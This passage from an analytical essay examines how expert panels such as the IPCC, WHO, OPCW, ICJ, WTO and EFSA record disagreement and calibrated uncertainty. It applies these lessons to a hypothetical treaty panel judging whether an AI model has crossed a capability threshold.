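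Brysse and colleagues saw the episode as part of a general pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In the comparisons they reviewed, IPCC projections had more often proved too low than too high. They suspected that the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals. Public criticism may encourage this caution. In one of their examples, NASA researchers warned in 1992 of a possible Arctic ozone hole, and newspapers accused them of crying wolf after a mild spell prevented it.

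The pattern is plausible, but the comparisons are few and overlap. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote the 2007 critique, both later studies of the episode and the 2023 review, so the four are not independent. Curry, who has often criticised the IPCC from the other side, agreed with these critics on the remedy. She wanted the report to include the full range of plausible scenarios and explain clearly what had changed since the previous report.

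Publishing the extremes also has drawbacks. The IPCC later included a very high projection based on the collapse of tall ice cliffs. Dartmouth's *Study Finds Highest Prediction of Sea-Level Rise Unlikely* (2024) describes research that found the underlying physics inaccurate. Mathieu Morlighem, one of the researchers, warned that planners use such figures when they consider building sea walls or moving people away from the coast. The IPCC had marked such projections as low confidence, so readers had grounds to discount them.

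### What governments approve

The 18-to-59 range appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials read. Scientists draft it from much longer chapters. Government delegates then go through it with them line by line, and a sentence stays in only if the meeting agrees on it. Velasco and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it commits all 195 member governments to the text and they can't easily disown it afterwards. But it also makes the process slower and brings political negotiation over what the summary stresses or softens.

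In Rahmstorf's account of the 2007 IPCC approval meeting in Paris, some delegates asked for a direct comparison with the 2001 sea-level figures. The meeting found this too complicated and settled for two short statements. Rahmstorf's own delegation, Germany's, proposed taking the constant-flow estimate out of the table, so that readers would know the table included no changes in ice flow. Nobody supported the idea, and one reason the IPCC authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The German delegation also tried, without success, to add that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003 when the measured rise was 1.8. That comparison appeared only in the full report.

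Rahmstorf took part in these disputes, and the other side may remember them differently. But he did not accuse any government of weakening the text for political reasons. The scientists had already decided to leave out the changes in flow, and the people at the meeting then failed to make the omission clearer, partly because they had too little time. A treaty panel reporting on a newly trained model would have even less time.

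IPCC rules do allow formal minority reports on these summaries, though Hulme notes that they are rarely used. If a panel reported a finding on a single AI model, line-by-line approval would also mean that the state whose company built the model could delay the most important sentence.

### Four missing names

The World Health Organization (WHO) does not ask governments to approve the findings of its advisory group on new pathogens. In 2021 it appointed 27 independent experts to the group and asked them, among other things, to assess how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Their report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025), appeared on 27 June with 23 authors.

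According to a footnote, the other four had asked not to be listed. They were Yungui Yang of the Beijing Institute of Genomics, Vladimir Dedkov of the Pasteur Institute in Russia, Sowath Ly of the Institut Pasteur du Cambodge, and Carlos Morel, who had also resigned from the group on 13 June. The footnote gives no reasons for the requests or the resignation.

The group could still tell states a good deal. It found that most of the available published evidence supported an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It had no new evidence that frozen goods had brought the virus to Wuhan's markets, and it found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation. It could not assess whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the health records of laboratory staff or the biosafety documents that WHO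 had requested. The group therefore neither accepted nor ruled out an accident, and it called the virus's origin inconclusive.

This is a careful account of what the data could not show, but it leaves out what the members disagreed about. The four may have thought the report was too hard on China or too soft, or they may have objected to something else, such as the procedure. Two of them work at institutes in China and Russia, so some readers will suspect political pressure, but the footnote gives them no way to test that suspicion. A government also cannot tell whether the four would have ranked the hypotheses differently.

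WHO's press release (2025) simplified the result further. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, thanked each of the 27 members and said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The release quoted the finding in favour of an animal origin but did not mention the missing names. A reader who remembered only the Director-General's sentence would have thought the experts favoured none of the explanations. In mid-August, IPS's *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) described widespread criticism that the report had failed to break new ground.

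On 26 February 2026, *Nature* published *COVID's origins*, an article by 23 of the WHO group's original 27 members (Kamat, *Where did COVID-19 come from?*). *COVID's origins* repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The 23 wanted to explain their position more accessibly because speculation about the origin and its use in politics had continued, and they were open about being 23 of the 27. Governments now had two long statements from the majority, but the official report still had only a footnote on the other members. According to Hulme, some philosophers think a panel gains authority when it publishes credible minority views, because readers can see that it gave them a fair hearing. The WHO group's readers had no way to judge whether it had given its minority a fair hearing.

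### Douma

Internal objections at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, reached the public through leaks. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, dozens of people died in the rebel-held town of Douma, near Damascus. In its final report of 1 March 2019, an OPCW fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to name a culprit. But if the two gas cylinders it examined had come from the air, suspicion would fall on the Syrian government, because the rebels had no aircraft.

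Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had inspected the cylinders in Douma, wrote an assessment that the mission did not adopt. He compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the buildings and concluded that both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His paper leaked in May 2019. A second inspector, who had helped draft the mission's interim report, complained to managers in June 2018 that an edited version overstated the evidence for chlorine, given the low concentrations of chlorinated compounds in the samples. Toxicologists the team consulted had also doubted that the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Both inspectors believed that the organisation had set aside relevant evidence without answering it.

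The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, had outside investigators look into the leaks and presented their results in February 2020. They found that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role. The second inspector had been a member, but he had never gone to Douma and had left the organisation in August 2018, before most of the analysis took place. By then the mission had also commissioned studies from independent experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. On this account, neither man had seen all the evidence. Arias said their views had no evidence behind them and stood by the report. Henderson disputed the description of his role.

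The inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality. It could establish what the two inspectors had seen, but it did not test Henderson's engineering or his colleague's chemistry. A separate OPCW team with the power to attribute attacks later considered the rival explanations. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people.

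That result supports the mission on the main point. But for almost four years, governments that wanted to weigh the objections had to rely on leaked papers and the organisation's statements about the people who wrote them. An annex in 2019 with the inspectors' arguments and the mission's replies would have let them compare the two. The OPCW could fairly have answered that it had no duty to publish the opinion of someone outside the mission. A panel that wants to record dissent, as courts do with signed opinions, must therefore decide in advance who its members are and what evidence each may see.

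### Three experts, two conditions

Voting produces an answer even when nobody changes their mind, and majority decisions can carry authority, as they do in courts and parliaments. But when a threshold has more than one condition, majority votes can contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit generalized it in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002).

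Suppose a model crosses the line only if it can do a certain laboratory-planning task and that ability would materially help a novice. Three experts vote.

| | Can the model do the task? | Would that ability materially help a novice? | Has the model crossed the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

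Each expert is perfectly consistent. The panel as a whole accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit studied voting methods that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, count all members equally, and decide every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement. They proved that no such method can guarantee the panel a complete and consistent set of answers.

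The panel could resolve this by voting on each condition and letting the conclusion follow, which here gives "crossed", or by voting only on the conclusion, which gives "not crossed". The experts' opinions are the same either way, so whoever drafts the ballot decides the outcome.

The two methods also lead to different mistakes. For example, three experts might each judge each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the model has crossed the line, they would detect it about 61 percent of the time by voting on the conditions and about 48 percent of the time by voting on the conclusion. If the model can do the task but this would not help a novice, voting on the conditions would raise a false alarm about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for voting on the conclusion.

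On these assumptions, a larger panel should vote on the conditions, because its majorities become more reliable as it grows. A vote on the conclusion becomes less likely to detect a crossing as the panel grows, because each expert has only a 49 percent chance of accepting both conditions. Real experts read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

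If the 60 members of the EU's panel split equally between the views of A, B and C on an alert that required both conditions, 40 would accept each condition. But only 20 would vote for the alert, which needs 31 votes.

Requiring a larger majority can prevent the contradiction. If a panel declares only what more than two-thirds of its members accept, it can never endorse both conditions and also deny the crossing, because a consistent expert can hold at most two of those three positions. But this rule can leave the panel with nothing to report, as in the example, where each position has exactly two-thirds support.

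B might change sides after a trial with novices, and C after a better attempt to get the model to do the task. A government that receives only the answer "not crossed" can't tell which of these tests to ask for.

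## Can confidence and likelihood terms carry a divided finding?

A panel can say how certain it is of its answer. "The model has probably not crossed the threshold" gives a government more information than "not crossed", provided that everyone understands "probably" in the same way. Calibrated language is meant to ensure this by using a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a defined degree of certainty. The IPCC has one of the most thorough versions, and a treaty panel would probably borrow from it. But a split panel has something unusual to convey, because its members may be certain of opposite things.

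### How the IPCC grades a finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system. Chapter authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop, explains that this means agreement in the scientific literature. It is not a count of the authors' own opinions.

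The writing team then combines its ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80 percent or any other number.

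As an optional last step, the authors may express a probability with a likelihood term if they can justify that probability from statistics, models or formally collected expert judgments.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
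| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use the terms with an asterisk where they fit. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe all the boundaries as "fuzzy", and they prefer a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 percent, or a full probability distribution when authors know enough to give one.

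Two of the rules are especially important for a finding about a threshold. The first is that authors should give a likelihood for a single event only if their confidence is high or very high, and they then don't need to state that confidence. A "likely" with no confidence level therefore implies that the finding rests on good evidence. The second is that authors should use "about as likely as not" only when they have positive grounds for a middling probability, not when they don't know.

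Mastrandrea and colleagues also wanted each chapter to include a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind its main findings. They warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts. A team that does this has a record of any split among its members, but the note includes no request to publish it.

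### From the first assessment to the seventh

The IPCC's working groups adopted its vocabulary for uncertainty gradually. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on that vocabulary, only the group on physical science used such terms in the first assessment. The group on climate impacts added confidence statements in the second. The IPCC tried to standardise the language for the third, but the group on cutting emissions did not adopt it until the fourth, in 2007, when each group could still choose its own approach. An outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, then recommended that the three groups rate evidence and agreement. The 2010 note followed, and the IPCC used it for the fifth and sixth assessments.

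The IPCC's 2010 guidance note still appears to apply to its seventh assessment, now under way. In a recent briefing, Skea and colleagues cite the note as the source of the IPCC's confidence statements and mention more detailed supplementary guidance only as an opportunity. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing, but Skea is its chair.

Members of the IPCC's core writing team had proposed a larger change in 2017. According to *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019), it would have replaced the five levels of confidence with five unranked kinds of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. Disagreement would have had its own label, "divergent", instead of being treated as one more reason for lower confidence.

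### How readers understand the terms

People disagree widely about what probability words mean, though *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews research suggesting that each person interprets them fairly consistently. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent, and another at least 75. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) covers 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words. "Very likely" averaged 84 percent, with wide variation within and between studies.

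A table of definitions does little to solve this problem. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the IPCC's terms in their 2009 paper, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, later reviewed this research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. People's readings of the terms matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, and access to the table improved the match only slightly. Some people put the terms in the wrong order.

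*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the largest test, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of the public. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC had printed them, together with the table. The other saw the numbers next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

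In every sample, people understood the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Including numbers in the sentence brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and, for the most extreme terms, doubled the share of readings that matched. It also helped people tell the terms apart and made readings more similar across languages. A treaty panel would have to report in several languages, so this greater similarity is a strong reason to print the numbers every time.

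The definitions are part of the trouble. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried to bring the cutoffs closer to everyday usage by deriving them from how American participants understood the four phrases. They then checked the new cutoffs against Australian and British answers. About 40 percent of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's, but most still fell outside them.

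These participants were members of the public, and officials who work with such reports every day may do better. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that people may adjust their reading of a term to how serious the outcome seems, and officials could still be prone to this. A government told that a model is "very unlikely" to help an amateur make a biological weapon may well act as if the chance were higher than 10 percent.

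### How authors and governments use them

IPCC authors also depart from the definitions. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of experts who were working on the sixth assessment and its special reports. Although 346 people opened the survey, many skipped questions. Among physical scientists, 81 percent said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53 percent of social scientists and 50 percent of engineers. This difference matters for a panel on AI, which would need people from all these fields.

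Kause and colleagues asked the experts what confidence level they would assign to each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Evidence affected the answers somewhat more than agreement did, perhaps because the note has more detail on how to judge evidence. When both were low, only 12 percent declined to assign a level, although under the guidance authors should not assign one in that case. If members of a treaty panel behaved the same way, they would report an open dispute as "low confidence", and a reader could easily conclude that everyone was unsure.

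The survey then paired "likely" and "very unlikely" with either high or medium confidence and asked respondents what range of probabilities each pair conveyed.

| | Ranges inside the IPCC's definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

When a likelihood term was paired with medium confidence, the experts moved both ends of their ranges towards 50 percent, although by the IPCC's definitions the confidence level should not change what a likelihood term means. Even specialists find the numbers hard to remember. Kause and colleagues' own paper wrongly gives the range for "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10 percent in one place and the range for "very likely" as 66 to 100 percent in another.

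Governments have also learned to use this vocabulary in negotiations. In 2021, delegates met online to approve the summary of the IPCC's physical-science report. *Uncertainty* recounts how Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" and complained that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. Its delegation also argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely" rather than "very likely", though neither term matches that probability in the IPCC's table. The chapter presents these interventions as a way to slow the meeting and raise doubts about statements that were hard to put into numbers. Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why the authors had called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact. If states have to approve a treaty panel's wording, they will probably bargain over its likelihood terms.

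### Does a panel need both scales?

Some critics doubt that the distinction between confidence and likelihood works at all. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes complaints that the differences between the IPCC's scales remain unclear. In interviews with Janzwood, some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others took confidence to be a judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. One expert in Kause and colleagues' survey used neither scale and reported only evidence and agreement, which they said could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement". If IPCC authors can't keep the scales apart, delegates probably can't either, and a panel might do better to give a number and leave confidence out.

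Confidence and likelihood scales measure different things. Suppose one model has gone through many good tests and its scores fall right at the threshold, while another has hardly been tested. An expert might give both a 50 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. Another test of the same kind would change little for the first model, but a single good test could move the estimate for the second to 5 or 95 percent. A government deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know which case it faces.

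Defenders can also point out that the 2010 rules try to prevent the confusion by telling authors that they should normally give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high. Readers should then rarely have to combine "likely" with "medium confidence", the kind of pairing that caused the most trouble in the survey. But IPCC reports do contain such pairings, and Kause and colleagues took some of their test sentences from those reports.

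Other defenders want to improve how authors arrive at confidence levels. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, concede that these levels often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. They would keep the framework but base the ratings on systematic reviews of the research. That is sensible for climate policy, which has many published studies to review, but a panel that has to assess an AI model a few weeks after its training will have almost none.

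The experts who moved "likely" towards 50 percent when confidence was only medium were being reasonable. Suppose an analysis gives an 80 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, but there is a 30 percent chance that the analysis is worthless. If it is worthless, the panel would say 50 percent. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 percent. If the panel reports this as "likely, medium confidence", a reader may apply the same discount again and get about 65 percent, just below the range for "likely". A panel can avoid this by stating whether its probability already allows for weaknesses in the evidence.

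American intelligence agencies have a simpler safeguard. Their standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, but it bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. An analyst would write that an attack is likely, then explain in another sentence how good the sources are. A treaty panel could easily copy this rule.

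A panel could not assume that members from different backgrounds shared a vocabulary. In the American standard, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, *Verbal probabilities*, 2019), whereas the IPCC's range is 0 to 10 percent. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) compares the IPCC's scale with those of EFSA and NATO, which also differ.

| | IPCC | EFSA | NATO | US intelligence |
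|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 66–90% | 60–90% | 55–80% |
| "Very likely" (NATO: "highly likely") | 90–100% | 90–95% | more than 90% | 80–95% |

An American intelligence analyst would call a 60 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold "likely", but a climate scientist would not. At 85 percent, the analyst would call it "very likely" and the climate scientist only "likely". Wintle and colleagues note that people often ignore the numerical guidelines for such terms, so a definition at the back of the report would not be enough.

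### Two panels with the same average

If all ten experts on a panel put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 50 percent, their average is 50 percent. The average is also 50 percent if five of them put the chance at 98 percent and the other five put it at 2 percent.

If the first panel has good tests that put the model right at the threshold, the IPCC's rules work well. The panel can write, "It is about as likely as not (33–66%) that the model has crossed the threshold." The evidence is robust and the members agree, so the panel doesn't need to mention confidence. But if the members chose 50 percent only because they had no idea, they should report that the evidence is limited and explain what is missing, instead of using that phrase.

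The second panel cannot honestly use the phrase either, because none of its members holds that opinion. No term in the table covers both 2 and 98 percent. If the tests are reasonably good but the members disagree about what they imply for real laboratory work, then under the IPCC's rules the panel would write something like "Medium evidence, low agreement that the model has crossed the threshold." It would give no likelihood, because its confidence as a group could not be high.

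This is much better than publishing the average. The government learns that the experts are divided and that the next step is to find out why. If the experts mean the same thing by the threshold, five of them must be badly wrong. More tests of the kind they have already seen may not help, since both groups accept the results of the earlier ones.

"Low agreement" leaves out most of what the government would want to know about the split. The panel could use the same phrase if seven members were sure that the model had crossed the threshold and three were sure that it had not, or if the numbers were reversed. It could also use the phrase if the ten members' probability estimates were spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent. The phrase also doesn't include the reason for the split, so the government can't tell whether to ask for another test or for a ruling on what the threshold means.

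The finding could omit a lone dissenter's view entirely. If nine members put the chance at 2 percent and one at 98, a panel might reasonably call that high agreement and report that a crossing is "very unlikely". But the ten estimates average 11.6 percent, which is too high for that term. The finding would be "very unlikely" if the panel reports the view that most members share and "unlikely" if it averages their estimates, and the reader would not know which it had done.

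A treaty panel would also have to define "agreement" as agreement among its own members rather than in the wider literature. Otherwise, "low agreement" might refer to a disagreement among researchers who have not seen the test results.

### Why "likely" is too wide for a yes-or-no finding

The IPCC's overlapping terms are less of a problem when they describe a quantity. In 2007 it judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2 to 4.5 degrees Celsius in the long run, and that less than 1.5 degrees was very unlikely. Most of the information is in the temperatures, and "likely" adds only that the range has at least about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

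A crossing either has happened or has not, so a finding about it gives only a probability. "Likely" means that the chance of no crossing is anywhere between zero and about one in three. This vagueness is more serious at the low end of the scale. Suppose a treaty requires tighter security around a model once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10 percent. If a panel reported that a crossing was "unlikely", the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 33 percent, and governments would not know whether to act. METR similarly complained that an answer of "under 50 percent" in Anthropic's staff survey can't support a finding of very low risk.

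A divided panel has a reason to choose the wider of two likelihood terms, because more of its members can accept it. If half the members think the probability of a crossing is 70 percent and the other half think it is 99 percent, all of them can sign "likely". The report would then show no disagreement, although one half sees a 30 percent chance that the treaty will restrict a model needlessly and the other half sees a 1 percent chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so a careful reader might guess that a panel would have written "very unlikely" if it could, and take "unlikely" to mean 10 to 33 percent. That guess could be wrong if the panel chose "unlikely" so that all its members could sign.

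Wide terms are common. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the calibrated terms in the physical-science part of the IPCC's fifth assessment. In its summary for policymakers, 58 percent of the 120 likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most extreme terms made up at most 8 percent in any part of the report. They considered this too cautious, given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Some of the caution may reflect honest uncertainty about particular findings, and the count can't show how often authors chose a wide term to settle an argument.

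### A wording that shows the split

Budescu recommended three changes to the IPCC's language that would suit a treaty panel even better. The terms should cover the whole scale from 0 to 100 percent without overlapping. Every term should come with a numerical range. Authors who know more should be free to narrow that range, so that if "likely" normally meant 60 to 85 percent, they could write "likely (65–75%)". EFSA's scale already avoids the IPCC's overlap between "likely" and "very likely".

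These changes would make a shared opinion more precise, but a divided panel also needs to separate the questions on which it agrees from the ones on which it does not. The IPCC's guidance has a useful tool for this. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to grade each of them separately. The threshold in the earlier voting example, with its two conditions of laboratory planning and material help to a novice, fits that advice well. The second panel could then write:

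> The model can do the laboratory-planning task (95–99%; robust evidence, high agreement). The panel is divided on whether that ability would materially help a novice. Five members think it almost certainly would (95–99%), and five think it almost certainly would not (1–5%). Both groups accept the test results but disagree about whether novices fail mainly in planning or in handling materials. The panel therefore gives no joint probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A supervised trial with novices would be the best way to settle the question.

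A government can work out that the first group's estimates imply a 90 to 98 percent chance that the model has crossed the threshold, while the second group's imply a chance of about 1 to 5 percent. If the treaty calls for a given measure when that chance is above 10 percent, the two groups' estimates lead to opposite decisions. The government also knows which experiment to ask for.

The statement is about 100 words long, and a minister's office may still cut it to "experts divided". The panel could use the label "divergent" from the 2017 proposal, which would at least make the short version harder to mistake for general uncertainty. It would also need a fixed procedure for collecting the numbers, so that members did not adjust them to one another before recording them. One sentence about the cause of the split may not satisfy members who believe their colleagues have made a dangerous mistake,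 particularly if those colleagues draft it.

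## How do separate and dissenting opinions work?

In a separate opinion, a panel member sets out their own view alongside the main finding. This gives a member who thinks the majority has made a dangerous mistake more room to explain why than a line in the majority's text would. A separate opinion is a dissent if it rejects the result, and a concurrence if it accepts the result for other reasons. Courts have the longest experience with separate opinions, but bodies that advise on food safety, investigate sanctions or assess intelligence have their own versions. The rules differ on who may write one, whether readers learn the author's name and nationality, where the text appears, and whether the majority has to answer it.

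### Signed opinions at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. Under Article 57 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, any judge may deliver a separate opinion when a judgment is not unanimous in whole or in part. Jhabvala explains that the ICJ and its predecessor have consistently read this right to cover both separate and dissenting opinions, by one judge or by several together, though some scholars had misgivings about the right in the predecessor's early years. The ICJ's rules require each judgment to name the judges in the majority. A judge who wants to record agreement or dissent without giving reasons can attach a short declaration.

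Separate and dissenting opinions follow the judgment, and the majority has no duty to answer them. Judges circulate drafts before the final vote, however, so the majority can still revise weak passages in the judgment.

In the South West Africa cases (ICJ 1966), the judges disagreed about how much a dissent may cover. Ethiopia and Liberia had asked the court to find that South Africa was violating its duties in what is now Namibia, partly by imposing apartheid there. The judges split 7 to 7, and the President, Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. The court held that the two countries had no legal right to bring the claim, so it did not rule on apartheid. Spender cited Article 57 in a declaration to argue that separate opinions should keep to the matters the judgment had dealt with. Several dissenters discussed apartheid at length anyway.

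A treaty panel could easily face the same dispute. Suppose the majority finds that the tests of a model were too weak to support any conclusion, while two members think the tests show that it crossed a threshold. Under Spender's rule, those two could argue only about the quality of the tests. It would be better to let dissenters answer the question the decision body asked, even if the majority did not answer it.

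### Anonymous opinions at the World Trade Organization

World Trade Organization (WTO) panels, which hear trade disputes between governments, may include individual opinions in their reports, but the opinions must be anonymous under Article 14.3 of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding. Article 17.11 sets the same rule for the standing Appellate Body, which heard appeals until December 2019, when it no longer had the three members that each case requires. Panelists serve in a personal capacity, and governments may not give them instructions.

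A panelist's individual view appears in the report without the panelist's name. The panel must discuss the arguments that the disputing governments made about its draft, but the rules don't require it to answer a dissenting panelist, so the report may not include a reply.

### Minority opinions at the European Food Safety Authority

EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority vote. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which set up EFSA, also says that "[m]inority opinions shall be recorded." The regulation on the EU's AI panel contains no such sentence.

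EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019) set out internal rules that took effect in January 2020 and have since been superseded. They required every member present to vote for or against a draft. Dissenters had to present their opinion no later than the meeting at which the panel was due to adopt the text. They also had to give arguments, identify the part of the text they disputed and put their names to the opinion. The panel then had to discuss it and record any comments in the minutes, which EFSA posted online. Members' other contributions to the deliberations stayed confidential.

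These rules suit a scientific panel better than the courts' rules do. The deadline gives the majority a chance to change its mind, and a dissent tied to a particular passage is hard to mistake for a general protest. However, the majority's reply appears only in the minutes. A minister's staff might read the opinion but will rarely look up the minutes, so a treaty panel should print the reply directly below the dissent.

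One of these opinions concerned bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastic bottles and food cans. In 2010 an EFSA panel saw no reason to change the tolerable daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One member agreed that the new studies could not justify a lower limit, but thought they raised enough doubt to make the existing one temporary. In 2015, EFSA's *No consumer health risk from bisphenol A exposure* described the limit then in force as temporary, pending long-term American research. In 2023 EFSA set a limit of 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram, 250,000 times lower than the 2010 figure. These later decisions don't prove that the member was right or influenced them, because new studies had appeared in the meantime, but governments had learned from the opinion in 2010 where the panel's finding was weakest.

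The 2023 limit led to a dispute with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). When two such agencies can't resolve a scientific disagreement, EU law requires them to publish a joint document that explains the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. In theirs, EMA (2023) and EFSA identified the exact step they disputed. Both accepted that bisphenol A had increased a certain type of immune cell in mice. EFSA considered this harmful because other research linked those cells to inflammatory disease. EMA wanted direct evidence that the increase leads to disease, and doubted that the result applied to humans. The agencies also defined harm differently.

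Experts who disagree about whether a model's test scores mean it would really help someone make a weapon could use the same structure. They would also need to give each side's overall probability, which the bisphenol document does not include.

UN sanctions panels, small groups of experts who report to the Security Council on violations, handle dissent less formally. A report may attribute an objection to "one expert" in a footnote, or a member may refuse to sign. In May 2011, diplomats told reporters that the Chinese member of the panel on North Korea had not signed its annual report. As with the four names missing from the WHO group's report, readers can tell from a missing signature that something is wrong, but they can't tell what the problem is.

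| | Who may write | Name and nationality | Where the text appears | Must the majority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | Any judge | Name printed, nationality publicly known | After the judgment | No |
| WTO | Any member hearing the case | Neither | Inside the report | No |
| EFSA (2020 rules) | Any panel member | Name only | In the panel's opinion | It must discuss the dissent, with any comments in the minutes |
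| UN sanctions panels | Any member, in practice | Usually neither | Footnote, or a missing signature | No |

### Listing every position side by side

A group can also list each member's position and confidence instead of giving a main finding. The US intelligence agencies did this for the origin of COVID-19. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them, published a summary in August 2021 and a further report in June 2023. The CIA announced a new position in January 2025.

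| | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an animal more likely | National Intelligence Council and four agencies (low confidence) | The same number | No change announced |
| Laboratory-related origin more likely | FBI (moderate) | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low), CIA (low) |
| Undecided | Three agencies | CIA and one other | One agency |

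The 2021 summary did not name the FBI, and the Department of Energy's confidence level comes from press reports.

No agency had to accept another's wording, and none was treated as a dissenter. The 2021 summary also reported what the agencies agreed on, including that the virus had not been developed as a biological weapon. It attributed the split largely to differences in how the agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, and to gaps in both.

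But readers of a list are likely to count the agencies on each side, and the count can mislead. In 2023 it was five to two for a natural origin, with two undecided. The agencies drew on much of the same information, so the five judgments for a natural origin were not independent. It is also unclear how much weight one agency's judgment with moderate confidence should get against five with low confidence. "Most likely, low confidence" could mean a probability of 55 percent or 80 percent, and the list gave no numbers. The FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but the 2023 report did not explain those reasons.

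Changes to a list need explaining too. The CIA announced its new position two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, took over as its director. Officials said that the review had begun under his predecessor and that the change came from re-examining existing evidence. A reader who saw only the new entry could not tell whether analysis or politics had caused the change. A treaty panel that used this format should give a date, a probability and a reason for every entry, and explain any later change.

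The format would work well if several national AI safety institutes had each tested the same model. With a separate entry for each member of a 40-person panel, it would be too long to read, but members with the same reasoning could share an entry.

### Do experts dissent for whoever appointed them?

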